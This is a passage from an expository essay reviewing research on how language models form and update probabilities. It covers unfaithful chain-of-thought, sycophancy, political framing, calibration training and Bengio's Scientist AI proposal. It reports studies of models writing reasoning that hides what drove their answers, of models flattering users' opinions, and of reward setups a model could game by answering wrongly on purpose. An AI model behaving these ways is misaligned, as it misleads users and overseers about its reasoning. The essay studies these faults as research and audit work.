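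The score was positive in 51 of the 54. It averaged 0.037 on forecasting and 0.103 on the value-laden claims, so the effect was strongest where nobody can score the answers. The slope applies to each step of reasoning, so if it stayed at 0.103 for five steps, two claims that started at 40% and 60% would end up about 33 points apart instead of 20.

The results for paper reviews are harder to interpret. The published average is 0.086, but it seems to include three negative scores as positive. With their signs restored, the average is 0.057. The three negative scores all came from a prompt that told the model to argue only for its existing belief, which should have increased entrenchment.

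Telling a model to consider that it might be wrong hardly helped. The average score was 0.072 with this prompt and 0.075 with no special prompt. Having two copies of a model debate each other worked better on forecasting, where none of the 18 scores was distinguishable from zero, but all 18 scores on paper reviews were positive.

### What a positive score can mean

A predictable update shows that something is wrong, but the error may be in the starting belief. Suppose a model cautiously gives 80% to claims that are true 85% of the time, then moves to 85% as it reasons. Its final answers are better calibrated than its first ones, but the change is still scored as entrenchment.

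The best evidence against this innocent explanation is that forecasting set-ups with Martingale Scores further from zero also had worse Brier scores. At a Martingale Score of about 0.04, forecasts were worse than always saying 50%. But the paper acknowledges in its limitations section that it didn't establish the same link for paper reviews, and the value-laden claims have no answers to compare with. Across the questions with answers, reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. The reasoning may therefore have added useful information while still giving too much weight to the models' initial beliefs.

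It is also unclear whose beliefs the test measured. A separate judge model, GPT-4o, read each chain of reasoning and gave a probability after each step. It was instructed to give its own assessment "as an independent third-party observer", not to report the belief that the reasoning expressed, so the scores may partly reflect how GPT-4o reacts to one-sided text. Two people each did the same task on about 20 problems and agreed fairly well with GPT-4o, with correlations of 0.88 and 0.72. But agreement about whether a belief is high or low doesn't show that GPT-4o measured small changes correctly.

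*From Drift to Coherence* (2026) applies the martingale property to a model's own sequence of answers. If the property holds, the model's probabilities settle towards a limit, which can be treated as its final belief.

An explicit probability argument is easier to test because it includes both a prior and a posterior. Someone could collect a few hundred such arguments from one model and fit the same line. They would also need to check the average change, because the slope doesn't measure uniform drift. A model that raised its probability for every claim by 10 points would have a Martingale Score of zero, since the drift would appear only in the constant.

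### Priors that a model doesn't state

In *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models by Inferring Prior Distributions*, Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026) infer a model's prior from its behaviour instead of asking the model for it. They use questions that contain no useful evidence, so any preference among the answers must come from the model. They read off the probability the model gives each possible answer before it picks one, and look for the prior that best explains these probabilities across many questions. If a model gives answer A 4 times the probability of answer B on one question and 9 times on another, the inferred prior makes A about 6 times as probable as B.

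Researchers first showed three small models strings of random letters and asked how far a cipher had shifted the alphabet. All 26 shifts were equally plausible, but every model favoured some over others. Google's Gemma 3 4B strongly favoured a single shift, perhaps because the traditional Caesar cipher uses a shift of 3.

They then used questions from a test of social bias. A question might describe an old person and a young person and ask which one is forgetful, without giving any clue. The model can choose the stereotyped answer, the opposite answer or "unknown", which is correct. The test's usual score combines two faults that the inferred prior separates. For example, Gemma 3 4B had similar scores on disability and religion. On disability, it rarely chose "unknown" and gave substantial probability to both other answers, so it was mainly overconfident. On religion, it mostly chose "unknown",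 but the remaining probability leaned towards the stereotype. These two faults resemble false precision and hidden bias, respectively.

Unlike most other tests, the method can detect a constant bias, but only because its questions have a known neutral answer. Questions about teenage depression have no such answer. The evidence is plentiful, and nobody knows what a neutral prior would be. Cheng and colleagues also didn't ask the models to state their priors, so the study can't show whether a stated prior of 40% would match the inferred one.

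### Bayesian hypocrisy

A model may judge the use of a base rate differently depending on who uses it. Vitali and Banaji (2026), in *Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy*, gave GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet a puzzle from an earlier study of people. In the puzzle, a man and a woman work at a hospital, one as a doctor and the other as a nurse. The models estimated the probability that the man was the doctor, before and after learning that one of the two had performed surgery. They also estimated what percentage of doctors and nurses perform surgery.

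Both models used gender as evidence. Claude's median prior that the man was the doctor was about 67%, and GPT-4o's was about 73%. In at least 99% of trials, they also estimated that 0% of nurses perform surgery, which implies that whoever operated must be the doctor. Claude's answer depended on the order of the questions. It was always 100% when Claude first gave the percentages of doctors and nurses who perform surgery, but the median was 95% when Claude gave them last.

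In a second study, the models worked through a similar problem about pilots and then read about a man and a woman who had both performed surgery. The models rated "Person X", who said that the man was more likely to be a doctor, from 1 to 7 on fairness, justness, accuracy and intelligence. People's median ratings were 3 or 4, GPT-4o's were 2 and Claude's were 1. Vitali and Banaji call this Bayesian hypocrisy, because the models condemned someone for using base rates just after using them themselves.

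The charge of hypocrisy is partly unfair. If no nurse ever operates, then the man and the woman are both certainly doctors, and Person X is wrong by the models' own figures. This objection applies less to a pilot study with other professions. Someone who puts out a fire isn't necessarily a firefighter, for example, so the low proportion of women among firefighters is still relevant. The models also rated Person X harshly in that case, but the pilot study didn't collect their own probabilities. Until someone combines the two tests, the evidence for hypocrisy is only suggestive. It is still a reason to be cautious about using a model to review an argument for bias, since the model may object to a base rate that it would use itself.

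### Reasoning written to fit an answer

Reading a model's argument is a good way to find bias only if the argument is faithful, meaning that the written reasoning produced the answer. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* (2026) uses "pre-committed answer" to mean one fixed before the model writes any steps. Researchers have looked for such answers by altering the steps. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes earlier tests by Lanham and colleagues, who cut the reasoning short, added mistakes or paraphrased it to see whether the answer changed.

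The most relevant evidence comes from a forecasting study, *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues, 2026). It tested Eternis-Forecaster, a family of models trained to forecast from news articles, by removing one article at a time and comparing the new forecast and reasoning with the old ones. In 460 cases the stated probability moved by more than 5 percentage points. In 107 of these, or 23%, the reasoning changed no more than it would between two runs of the same prompt.

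That 23% is rough because each probability averaged only three runs, so some of the movement may have been chance, and because the comparison of the reasoning relied on overlap in wording. The model disclosed the influence of false evidence more often. When Sarfati and colleagues added a misleading article to 489 questions, the model accepted and cited it on 81% of them, and accepted it without mentioning it on only 2.5%.

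A larger version of the model also answered immediately, with no reasoning. Its stated confidence was nearly the same as when it reasoned first, with a correlation of 0.90 across questions. The immediate answer matched its answer after reasoning on 67% of questions, and reasoning raised accuracy by only 1.9 percentage points. When the immediate answer was wrong, the model corrected it after reasoning 4% of the time and gave the same wrong answer 72% of the time. For this model, much of the written reasoning explained a forecast it would have made anyway.

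Other studies suggest the same thing. *Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) found that when a model gave opposite answers to the same question under different conditions, its step-by-step reasoning usually stayed very similar, with GPT-4o as the exception. In *Simulated Ignorance Fails* (2026), models had to forecast past events as if they didn't know the outcomes. Models trained for reasoning wrote explanations with the least sign of leaked knowledge, but were the worst at forecasting as if they really didn't know.

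Unfaithful explanations may be a greater problem on disputed questions. *Reasoning in Two Dimensions* (2026) found that the more uncertain a model was about its answer, the less the answer depended on the written reasoning. The correlations ranged from 0.33 to 0.80 across models and datasets. How much an answer depended on the reasoning was not consistently linked to whether it was correct, so a right answer can come with an unfaithful explanation.

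### Changing a stated ratio

The most direct test of an explicit probability argument would be to change one of its numbers and let the model continue, but no published study appears to have done this. The closest is *Superficial Reflection or Genuine Thought?* (2025), which replaced individual reasoning steps with bad ones and had the model write the rest again. The model often reached the right answer anyway, so many steps were redundant, but the experiment covered only ten questions.

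In the social media argument, someone could change the first likelihood ratio from 2.5 to 1.2 and leave the others unchanged. The answer should then fall from 87% to 76%. If the model still gave 87%, its answer clearly didn't depend on the calculation. However, current models can multiply four numbers, so most would probably pass this test.

A harder version would change the first ratio before the model chooses the others. If the model is biased toward a conclusion near 87%, it may compensate by choosing 3.3 and 2.5 for the remaining findings instead of 2 and 2. The arithmetic would be correct and every written step would affect the answer, so the argument would pass an ordinary test of faithfulness, and the compensation would show only in a comparison with the original ratios.

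### The user's opinion

Models' tendency to agree with their users is called sycophancy. It is hard to measure on a disputed question because the user's opinion may be evidence. For example, if the user is a doctor who thinks a patient has pneumonia, the model should raise its estimate that the patient has it.

*BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) tests for bias by comparing the effect of the user's opinion with that of a stranger's. Models estimated the probability of an outcome from some evidence, first with no opinion in the prompt, then with a named person's belief that the outcome would occur, and then with the same belief stated by the user as "I believe". If the opinion mattered only as evidence, it should change the estimate by the same amount whoever held it. The questions covered how a conversation would end, whether an action was culturally acceptable, and whether an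 action was moral, a question with no answer key.

The user's opinion had more effect than the stranger's on every model in the main comparison, but the size of the difference varied greatly. If the published changes in log-odds use natural logarithms, a user's opinion would move the smallest model, Llama 3.2 1B, from 50% to about 76%, while a stranger's would hardly move it. From the same starting point, GPT-4o mini would move to about 60% with a user's opinion and 58% with a stranger's, and Claude Haiku 4.5 would move to 54% and 52%.

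An extra two percentage points is equivalent to a likelihood ratio of about 1.08. This would be harmless in a single judgement, but if the user's opinion shifted each of ten ratios by that much, it would raise a probability of 50% to 68%. Atwell and colleagues measured the effect of the user's opinion on the final probability, so nobody knows whether it enters each ratio separately.

They also asked the models for the prior and for the probability of the evidence with and without the outcome, then used Bayes' rule to calculate what the posterior should have been. Even with no opinion in the prompt, the calculated and stated posteriors typically differed by about 20 percentage points for GPT-4o mini and 27 for Claude Haiku 4.5. Models like these would therefore often give inconsistent probabilities if a user asked for the parts of an argument separately.

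Sycophancy sometimes narrowed the gap between a model's answer and the probability implied by its own inputs. For example, the inputs might imply 80% when the model's answer is 65%. If the user's opinion then raises the answer to 75%, a check that measured only coherence would record an improvement, even though the opinion added no evidence.

### Political wording and audience

Models can also infer a user's views from the words the user chooses. Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, tested ten models on contentious topics in the United States, the United Kingdom and Australia. They wrote pairs of questions that differed only in politically loaded terms, such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". Changing the terms reversed the side a model supported in 16.9% of pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Stating the user's ideology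 also moved answers towards it, and had more effect than stating the user's race, gender, age or education.

These results concern positions on a five-point scale, not probabilities. Loaded terms also differ somewhat in meaning, so a small shift may be reasonable. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues found a larger effect, 1.14 points compared with 0.74, when they changed the premise of the question. That result is harder to interpret because a model would appear to have changed sides if it agreed with two compatible statements, such as that immigration strains public services and that it helps the economy.

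If a prompt both names the user's ideology and states the user's opinion, researchers can't tell which one influenced the model's answer. *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) separates the two by testing four versions of each prompt: with only the ideology, only the opinion, both, or neither.

The intended reader can also affect a model's estimate. In an informal test, GPT-4o estimated the probability that researchers would solve AI alignment by 2040. Asking it to reassure its reader raised the estimate by nearly 30 percentage points. The test used only one question and eight runs per prompt, so the result only illustrates what to look for.

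### A practical audit

To test an explicit probability argument, a user can keep the evidence the same, change something that shouldn't matter, and ask again in a new conversation.

| Change | What a consistent model does | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Repeat the prompt unchanged | Gives similar numbers | The answer is partly noise |
| Ask for the probability that the claim is false | Gives answers that add up to 100% | It favours whatever the question proposes |
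| Reorder the evidence | Gives the same ratios | Position affects weight |
| Swap the political labels | Gives the same ratios | It treats the two sides differently |
| Change "Maria believes" to "I believe" | Gives about the same answer | Sycophancy |
| Reverse a finding | Moves the other way by the right amount | It reads evidence one-sidedly |

The repeated runs come first because they show how large a difference must be before chance is an unlikely explanation. If a model's answers typically vary by 8 percentage points from run to run, the averages of two sets of ten runs can easily differ by up to 7 points by chance. Running more tests also makes a false alarm more likely. Six independent comparisons, each with a 5% chance of a false alarm, have a 26% chance of producing at least one.

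Swapping labels works best with invented cases. An auditor could describe a study of a tax cut under a Republican governor, then change the governor to a Democrat. With real politicians, the model may have information that justifies different answers. Comparing the individual ratios is also better than comparing only the final probability, since a higher weight on one finding can hide a lower weight on another.

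Reversing a finding is the most useful test for an explicit argument, because it applies the martingale property to a single likelihood ratio. Suppose a model assigns a survey a 60% chance of finding more depression among heavy users if social media is a main cause, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The ratio for that finding is 2. If the survey doesn't find it, the ratio has to be 40% divided by 70%, or 0.57. In a fresh conversation, the auditor tells the model that the survey found no difference and asks for a ratio. If the model gives 1, treating the result as uninformative, it is counting the evidence only when it supports the claim. From a prior of 40%, its probability would rise to 57% if the survey found a difference and stay at 40% if it didn't, so the expected rise before the survey would be 7 points.

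The audit takes little effort and works on any model a user can query. Access to a model's internal activity makes another test possible. Sarfati and colleagues trained a small classifier, called a probe, on that activity to estimate whether a forecast was correct. When removing an article moved the forecast but not the written reasoning, the probe's estimate moved in the same direction as the forecast 79% of the time. Such probes might therefore detect influences missing from the written reasoning, though this one was trained on questions with known answers.

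### A bias that is stable and coherent

The audit can't detect a bias that stays the same under every change the auditor makes. Suppose a leaning absorbed in training makes a model give each of ten neutral findings a ratio of 1.5, as in the earlier example. The model gives the same ratios whatever the order of the findings, the user or the political labels. It reverses the ratio correctly when the auditor reverses a finding, and its probabilities for the claim and its opposite add up to 100%. It therefore passes every test in the table, even though ten neutral findings have moved it from even odds to 98%.

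The model's Martingale Score wouldn't necessarily reveal the bias either. The martingale property requires updates to average out under the model's own expectations, and by its own likelihoods they do. Its beliefs would drift towards the claim only if findings it treats as favourable turned up more often than it expected, as in this example, where it counts all ten as favouring the claim. Even then, the drift could occur because the claim is true. To call it a bias, someone would need to know how often such findings really occur when claims like this are true and when they are false.

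The audit also starts from a fixed list of evidence, so it doesn't test what the model would have left out. An auditor can partly make up for this by asking one copy of the model to collect evidence for the claim, another to collect evidence against it, and a third to weigh the combined list. This would help recover findings that the model knows but tends not to mention, though not findings that were missing from its training text. The copy that weighs the evidence also has the same leaning as the others.

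Comparing different models can reveal a bias that only one of them has. If five models from different companies assign a finding likelihood ratios of 1.1, 1.2, 1.1, 1.3 and 4, the 4 needs an explanation. Agreement is much less informative than disagreement, because the companies train on much of the same text. If all five models had given 1.2, that would be only weak evidence that 1.2 is right.

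## What training on forecasts and Bayesian examples changes

Further training might remove a bias that a model picked up in earlier training, depending on what the further training rewards. A developer can score only the final probability, regardless of how the model reached it. The developer can also train the model to copy an ideal reasoner, or have a judge grade the written argument, which is the only one of the three methods that assesses the argument itself.

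### Rewarding the final number

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a task several times, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the better ones more likely. For a forecast, the reward can be the Brier score with its sign reversed:

reward = −(forecast − outcome)²

Suppose a model makes three attempts at one question and forecasts 20%, 40% and 60%, and the event doesn't happen. The rewards are −0.04, −0.16 and −0.36, which average about −0.19. Training then strengthens the reasoning that led to 20%, slightly strengthens the reasoning that led to 40%, and weakens the reasoning that led to 60%.

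In *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting* (2026), Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues, including Tetlock, trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B this way on 7,076 questions about news events. The events had already happened, but the model saw only articles published before a cut-off date. They compared five proper scoring rules as rewards and tested the resulting models on 965 other questions.

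| Reward | Brier score | Calibration error | Average length (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 0.186 | 0.110 | 663 |
| Brier | 0.165 | 0.057 | 1,089 |
| Logarithmic | 0.165 | 0.043 | 454 |
| Spherical | 0.168 | 0.054 | 363 |
| Beta, focused on low probabilities | 0.168 | 0.045 | 790 |
| Beta, focused on probabilities near 50% | 0.173 | 0.095 | 2,692 |

The calibration error is the average gap between the forecasts in each of ten bins and how often the events happened. It was about 11 percentage points for the original model and about 4 for the model trained with the logarithmic reward.

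About 28.5% of the test events happened, so forecasting that base rate for every question would have given a Brier score of 0.204. The original model did only slightly better, and training roughly doubled its margin over that baseline. Taking the median of five forecasts from the original model gave about a third of that improvement. The differences between the best rewards are less certain. When Turtel and colleagues repeated training with the Brier and logarithmic rewards from three random starting points each, the ranges of Brier scores overlapped.

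They also used a statistical model to split the improvement into the parts due to less bias, more information and less noise. Bias here means that forecasts are too high or too low on average. Information is the part of the forecasts' variation that tracks what happens, and noise is the part that doesn't. With the Brier reward, the model's estimated score improved by 9.9%, with less bias contributing 5.8 percentage points, more information 3.7 and less noise 0.4. With the logarithmic reward, the total was almost the same, but more information contributed only 1.3 points and less noise 2.6.

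The largest part of the gain came from correcting the overall level of the forecasts. After training, the models gave low probabilities much more often, which suits a set of questions where most of the events don't happen. This improved the forecasts, but the bias it corrected is different from the hidden bias in an explicit probability argument.

The reward also depended only on the model's final number, so, like a tournament score, it was the same for good and bad likelihood ratios that led to the same forecast. The model that wrote the longest reasoning had the worst Brier score of the five trained models. That comparison used one training run per reward, and three of the five researchers work for Lightning Rod Labs, whose software generated the questions.

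### Noise and a distorted reward

Rewarding forecasts on single outcomes makes training noisy. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (Levy, 2025) gives the example of rolling a die. The right probability of a six is about 17%, but if a six comes up, that forecast gets a reward of −0.69, while an overconfident forecast of 100% gets a perfect 0. The 17% forecast earns a higher average reward, but only over many rolls.

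To see how much this noise slows learning, Levy took school arithmetic problems with answers between 25 and 75 and treated each answer as a percentage chance. He rewarded the model according to a random yes or no drawn with that chance. The model ended up closer to one trained on the exact answers in one run, and closer to one that had learned only the correct format in another.

Levy's solution was to reward the model for matching the prediction market price instead of the outcome. A very small model trained this way on 512 popular questions came closer to market prices than Claude 3.5 Sonnet did. But this comparison measures how well a model imitates a market, and disputed questions seldom have one. The results of Turtel and colleagues suggest that training on outcomes works well enough when there are thousands of them.

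A routine training step can also stop a proper scoring rule from encouraging honest probabilities. Many developers divide each reward by the spread of the rewards for the same question. *ALPHABET* (Ye, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) shows that this can change which probability the model learns to report. Suppose the right answer is 70%, and the model's attempts cluster around it. Their Brier rewards vary more than twice as much when the event doesn't happen as when it does, so dividing by the spread gives less weight to the cases where it doesn't. By Ye and colleagues' formula, training would then push the model towards about 84%. Ye and colleagues left this step out, as did Turtel and colleagues.

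*ALPHABET* also trains the model to find its own evidence. The model forecasts the same event on several dates, searching only the news available on each. It can then err by missing evidence or by misjudging the evidence it finds. Accuracy rose from 41.6% to 50.5% on one test, where many questions had more than two possible answers. Ye and colleagues also had one version of the model interpret evidence collected by another, and found that training had improved both search and interpretation.

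### Rewarding correct answers and stated confidence

On questions with an answer key, such as maths problems, developers usually give a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess earns as much as a well-founded answer, so models learn to guess confidently. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, add a penalty for misplaced confidence:

reward = correct − (confidence − correct)²

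"Correct" is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. At 90% confidence, a right answer earns a reward of 0.99 and a wrong answer earns −0.81. If an answer has a probability *p* of being right and the model reports that probability, its expected reward is *p*². The model therefore does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

With some proper scoring rules, a model could learn to give wrong answers on purpose. Under a logarithmic penalty, a model that honestly reports 50% confidence has an expected reward of about −0.19, while one that gives a wrong answer and reports 0% confidence gets 0.

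Damani and colleagues call their method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. They used it to train a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, on 20,000 questions that required combining facts from several paragraphs, after removing some of those paragraphs. The model answered 62.1% of test questions correctly, about the same as the 63.0% from ordinary training, but its calibration error was 0.03 instead of 0.37.

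They also tested whether having the model analyze its uncertainty in writing helps. Asking the ordinarily trained model for such an analysis lowered its calibration error only from 0.37 to 0.34. The RLCR model's error was 0.09 without the analysis and 0.03 with it, so most of the improvement came from the reward.

Rewarding a model for accurate probabilities doesn't guarantee that they match its reasoning. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) extended RLCR so that the model gives several answers, each with a probability. In a sample output about a patient coughing up blood, the model ranks pneumonia second and bronchitis third, then gives both 30%. The reward compares each probability with the correct diagnoses, not with the ranking.

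### Imitating an ideal reasoner

Bayesian teaching, the method behind the post by van Steenkiste and Linzen, trains a model to copy the guesses of a program that applies Bayes' rule exactly. Qiu, Sha and colleagues developed it with a simulated flight-booking task (*Bayesian Teaching Enables Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, 2025).

In each of five rounds, an assistant sees three flights that differ in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. It recommends one and then learns which one the user wanted. The user never states any preferences, so the assistant has to infer them. There are 624 possible users, each with different preferences. One might care a lot about price and slightly prefer fewer stops.

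The program, called the Bayesian Assistant, starts by treating all 624 possible users as equally likely, at 0.16% each. If the user picks a cheap flight with two stops, and only 208 of the possible users would have picked it, the program rules out the others and raises each of the 208 to about 0.48%. It uses these probabilities to choose its next recommendation, and repeats the process after every round.

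Qiu and colleagues then trained models on two kinds of example. In one, the assistant always recommended the flight the user wanted. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian Assistant would have recommended, which was often wrong in the early rounds. The results for Gemma 2 9B, a small Google model, were:

| Assistant | Correct after round 1 | Correct after round 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma, untrained | 37% | 37% |
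| Gemma, trained on correct answers | 50% | 61% |
| Gemma, trained on Bayesian guesses | 57% | 76% |
| Bayesian Assistant | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would be right 33% of the time, so the untrained model had learned almost nothing from the user's choices. Asking untrained models to reason step by step didn't help much. The model learned more from the Bayesian Assistant's guesses, which were sometimes wrong, than from the right answers. This is probably because nobody could work out the right answer in the first round from the evidence available, so a model trained to give it learns to guess. The Bayesian Assistant's guess is always the best use of the evidence so far, which a model can learn to copy.

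The skill carried over to other tasks. With no further training, the trained Gemma was 66% accurate after five rounds of recommending hotels, compared with 37% for the untrained model. In online shopping with real product descriptions, where the researchers couldn't build an ideal reasoner, the figures were 73% and 54%. The researchers also recruited 500 people to choose flights. The trained models improved from round to round with these users too. The untrained models started well, because many people want cheap flights and the models' prior was therefore already good, but they didn't improve.

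Qiu and colleagues' method teaches the model to update by itself, whereas BIRD leaves the final calculation to a formula. But they tested the training only on small models, and those models chose flights and products rather than writing arguments with priors and ratios.

The flight task also has a correct prior and correct likelihoods, because the researchers created the users. Nobody can build a teacher with correct probabilities for a dispute like the one over the origin of COVID-19. Miller would have taught a model that the market cluster had a likelihood ratio of 10,000, and Wilf would have taught it a ratio of 3. A model that learned to imitate either man perfectly would update coherently and reach his conclusion.

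### Grading the reasoning

A developer who can't wait for outcomes can have another model grade the reasoning. Chai, Liao and colleagues (2026) trained a forecasting system called DeepForecaster this way in *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting*. Like Murphy's system, DeepForecaster keeps a written record of its probabilities and evidence. After each stage of research, it discards the raw search results and continues from the record.

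The judge, GLM-5.2, grades each stage without access to the outcome. It scores the searches, the treatment of sources, the reasoning, the probabilities and the accuracy of the record. Each of these has three criteria worth up to 2 points, and the reward is the share of points earned. Fabricating a fact or distorting the record brings a reward of −1 instead.

One of the probability criteria is that a model should change its probability in proportion to the new evidence. A model that jumped from 40% to 87% after reading one weak survey would get no points for this criterion, but it is only one of fifteen equally weighted criteria. Under the judge's instructions, a model can get full marks without a formal Bayesian calculation. It can also change its probability after rethinking old evidence, as Gemini did when it combined two known facts about the WorldAtlas maps.

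Chai and colleagues trained Qwen3.6, a model with 35 billion parameters, first on examples of good record-keeping and then on the grades, using two reinforcement learning methods, PPO and GRPO. The table shows Brier scores on 229 questions from ForecastBench and 126 from the prediction market Polymarket. Some of the Polymarket scores are calculated from the published gap between each model and the market.

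| Version | ForecastBench | Polymarket |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.198 | 0.221 |
| With the record, no training | – | 0.193 |
| With the record, trained on examples | 0.192 | 0.162 |
| The same, then graded (PPO) | 0.151 | 0.147 |
| The same, then graded (GRPO) | 0.176 | 0.160 |
| No record, graded (PPO) | 0.197 | 0.238 |
| No record, graded (GRPO) | 0.179 | 0.162 |
| Market price | – | 0.134 |

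On Polymarket, most of the improvement came before any grading. The record and the examples lowered the score by 0.059, and grading then lowered it by another 0.015 or 0.002, depending on the method. Grading helped more on ForecastBench. Without the record, grading helped with GRPO but not with PPO, which made the Polymarket forecasts worse. The question sets are small, so the smaller differences could easily be due to chance.

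The final PPO version beat GPT-5.5, which scored 0.184 on ForecastBench, but GPT-5.5 did not have the record. No version beat the market. The systems could also look up market prices, and the judge accepted a price as a basis for a forecast. When asked whether a character in a television series would say "leprechaun", the GRPO version raised its probability from 4% to 95%, partly because it had found a high price on Polymarket.

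Chai and colleagues never removed the rule against unsupported jumps while keeping the other criteria, so the comparisons don't isolate its effect. The effect on confidence was mixed. All 26 Polymarket forecasts that the PPO version made with more than 90% confidence were right. But as the GRPO version researched ForecastBench questions, its average confidence rose from 69.8% to 74.9% while its Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.176 to 0.183.

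### Whether judges reward the look of rigour

Chai and colleagues turned to grading because outcomes didn't reveal bad reasoning. They checked 150 forecasts on 30 Polymarket questions by hand and found that those with reasoning errors were right about as often as those without. Outcomes are therefore a poor way to find flawed arguments, but it may also be that the flaws people notice have little effect on accuracy. If so, training a model to avoid them would produce better-looking arguments and similar forecasts.

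The mathematical case for this grading assumes that a stage's grade matches how much that stage improved the expected final result. When questions resolve, one can check whether high grades went with good forecasts. On a disputed question, the only signal is the judge model's own assessment. If the judge rates the evidence against social media as strong, it will grade a large rise in probability as proportionate, and training will teach the other model to do the same. The judge's bias would then pass to that model through grades meant to measure sound reasoning.

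The judge may also prefer text that looks rigorous, a risk the researchers anticipated by instructing it not to reward length, self-praise or the vocabulary of the grading criteria. After training on the grades, the models wrote 16% to 26% more reasoning. The addition could be useful reasoning or text that only raises the grade, and we can't tell which from length alone. None of the studies discussed here directly tests whether graders favour false precision. A direct test could show a judge pairs of arguments with identical evidence, where one argument in each pair adds invented likelihood ratios to two decimal places.

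### The Scientist AI proposal

The most ambitious plan for training towards Bayesian probabilities is Scientist AI, from a group led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Its main purpose is safety, and the group wants a system that predicts the world without having goals. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) first described the system, which would answer a question by averaging the predictions of all possible theories, weighted by their posterior probabilities. If one theory has a 60% probability and gives an event a 90% chance, and the only other theory gives it a 20% chance, the answer is 62%.

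*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes how to train such a system. Software would first relabel the training text. A newspaper's statement that social media harms teenagers would become the fact that this newspaper said so on a certain date. Only direct measurements, proofs and the like would count as facts about the world. The system would then have to explain why people made these statements, always considering the possibility that they are true.

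Relabelling should also help the system avoid counting a copied newspaper report twice, because it could consider whether the second paper copied the first. The system could show the user the explanations it considered. Training would penalise probabilities that contradict each other.

The plan also forbids any reward based on the effects of an answer, including whether users liked it. That should remove one cause of sycophancy. Bengio and colleagues call the resulting system honest, in the sense that only the prior, the kind of model and the data determine its answers. They say clearly that such a system can still be wrong.

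More computing power would bring the system closer to the Bayesian posterior, but the posterior may be far from the truth. The group's earlier paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024), proves that the posterior settles on the true theory as data accumulate, if the prior gives that theory some probability. Most disputed questions don't have enough data for this to happen.

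Bengio and colleagues answer several objections, including that many contested claims may be neither true nor false. They reply that "A said X" is true or false even if X is neither, so the system can still learn from contested claims. But they limit their guarantees of accuracy to claims with a definite truth value. For example, the guarantees may not cover "Social media is a main cause of teenage depression" until someone defines "main".

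Another objection is that the system would rarely see confirmed facts outside science and mathematics, so it might not learn what "X is true" means in everyday subjects. They reply that a claim's truth usually explains many people's statements more simply than a separate explanation for each one would, but they describe this as an assumption that needs testing.

This training seems weakest where the sources share a leaning. Suppose 90 of 100 articles blame social media. Social media might be to blame, or journalists might find the idea appealing. If both explanations make the 90 articles equally likely, the likelihood ratio is 1, and the articles leave the system at its prior. Experiments could provide evidence that separates the two explanations, but relabelling the articles can't.

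The plan is also unfinished. The paper lists requirements for the relabelling software but gives no complete method for building it. Its case for accuracy rests on assumptions, with no results from a trained system.

### Carrying calibration over to disputed questions

None of the studies discussed here tests whether calibration learned on resolvable questions carries over to disputed ones, because every transfer test they report uses questions with known answers. Qiu and colleagues trained models on flight recommendations and tested them on hotels and shopping, where the user's choice is the correct answer. Turtel and colleagues tested their models on more news questions of the same kind.

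The most useful hint comes from Damani and colleagues, who took the model they had trained on multi-paragraph questions and tested it on six other question sets, covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. Its calibration error was 0.21, compared with 0.40 for the untrained model and 0.46 after ordinary training, so some calibration transferred. But the error was still seven times the 0.03 it had on the kind of question it was trained on, and an argument about the causes of depression is much further from that training than a trivia question is.

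They also ran a coherence check, which would work on disputed questions too. They asked the model for several answers to each question and added up its confidence in the distinct ones. If only one answer can be right, the total shouldn't exceed 100%. The total was close to 100% on familiar questions and often higher on unfamiliar ones, though less so than after ordinary training.

Some lessons from forecasting could do harm. A model trained on news questions learns to give lower probabilities because most of the events people ask about don't happen. If it did the same with a disputed claim, its answer would depend on the wording. If it would otherwise say 50% and this habit lowered its answer by 10 points, it would give 40% to the claim that social media is a main cause and, in a new conversation, 40% to the claim that it isn't. Nobody seems to have compared a model's answers to such opposite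 claims, or its Martingale Scores on value-laden claims, before and after forecast training.

Training on outcomes could reduce a political leaning if the leaning affects forecasts that can be checked against what happened. A model that exaggerates the harm done by minimum wages should make bad forecasts about employment after minimum wages rise, and training would penalise it for them. This applies Karnofsky's advice to replace a disputed question with resolvable ones. But the training set has to contain enough such questions. If 20 questions out of 1,000 concern minimum wages and the model is 15 percentage points too high on each, those errors add at most 0.3 points to its overall calibration error. A model can therefore look well calibrated on the whole set while keeping a strong bias on the subject a user asks about.

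## How readers respond to numbers in an argument

A bias that survives training does less harm if readers notice it. Explicit numbers might help them notice it by exposing the assumptions behind a conclusion, as Karnofsky argues, or might make a weak argument look rigorous. Most experiments on readers measure how much a message changes their beliefs or how much they trust it. Fewer test whether readers can find the weak premise in an argument, which Karnofsky's case depends on.

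### Precise figures and equations

People take a precise number as a sign that the speaker is confident. In a 2014 study by Jerez-Fernandez, Angulo and Oppenheimer, participants judged people who gave answers like "2,611 miles" to be more confident than people who said "2,600 miles". In a second experiment, 163 people played a price-guessing game with suggestions from audience members, such as $60 or $63. When choosing advisers for later rounds, they preferred those who gave more precise figures, according to InvestmentNews' *More precise numbers = more investment confidence*. The Association for Psychological Science's *Precisely right. No doubt. Trust me* warns that charlatans could exploit this preference, because it is based on how confident advisers seem and not on their expertise.

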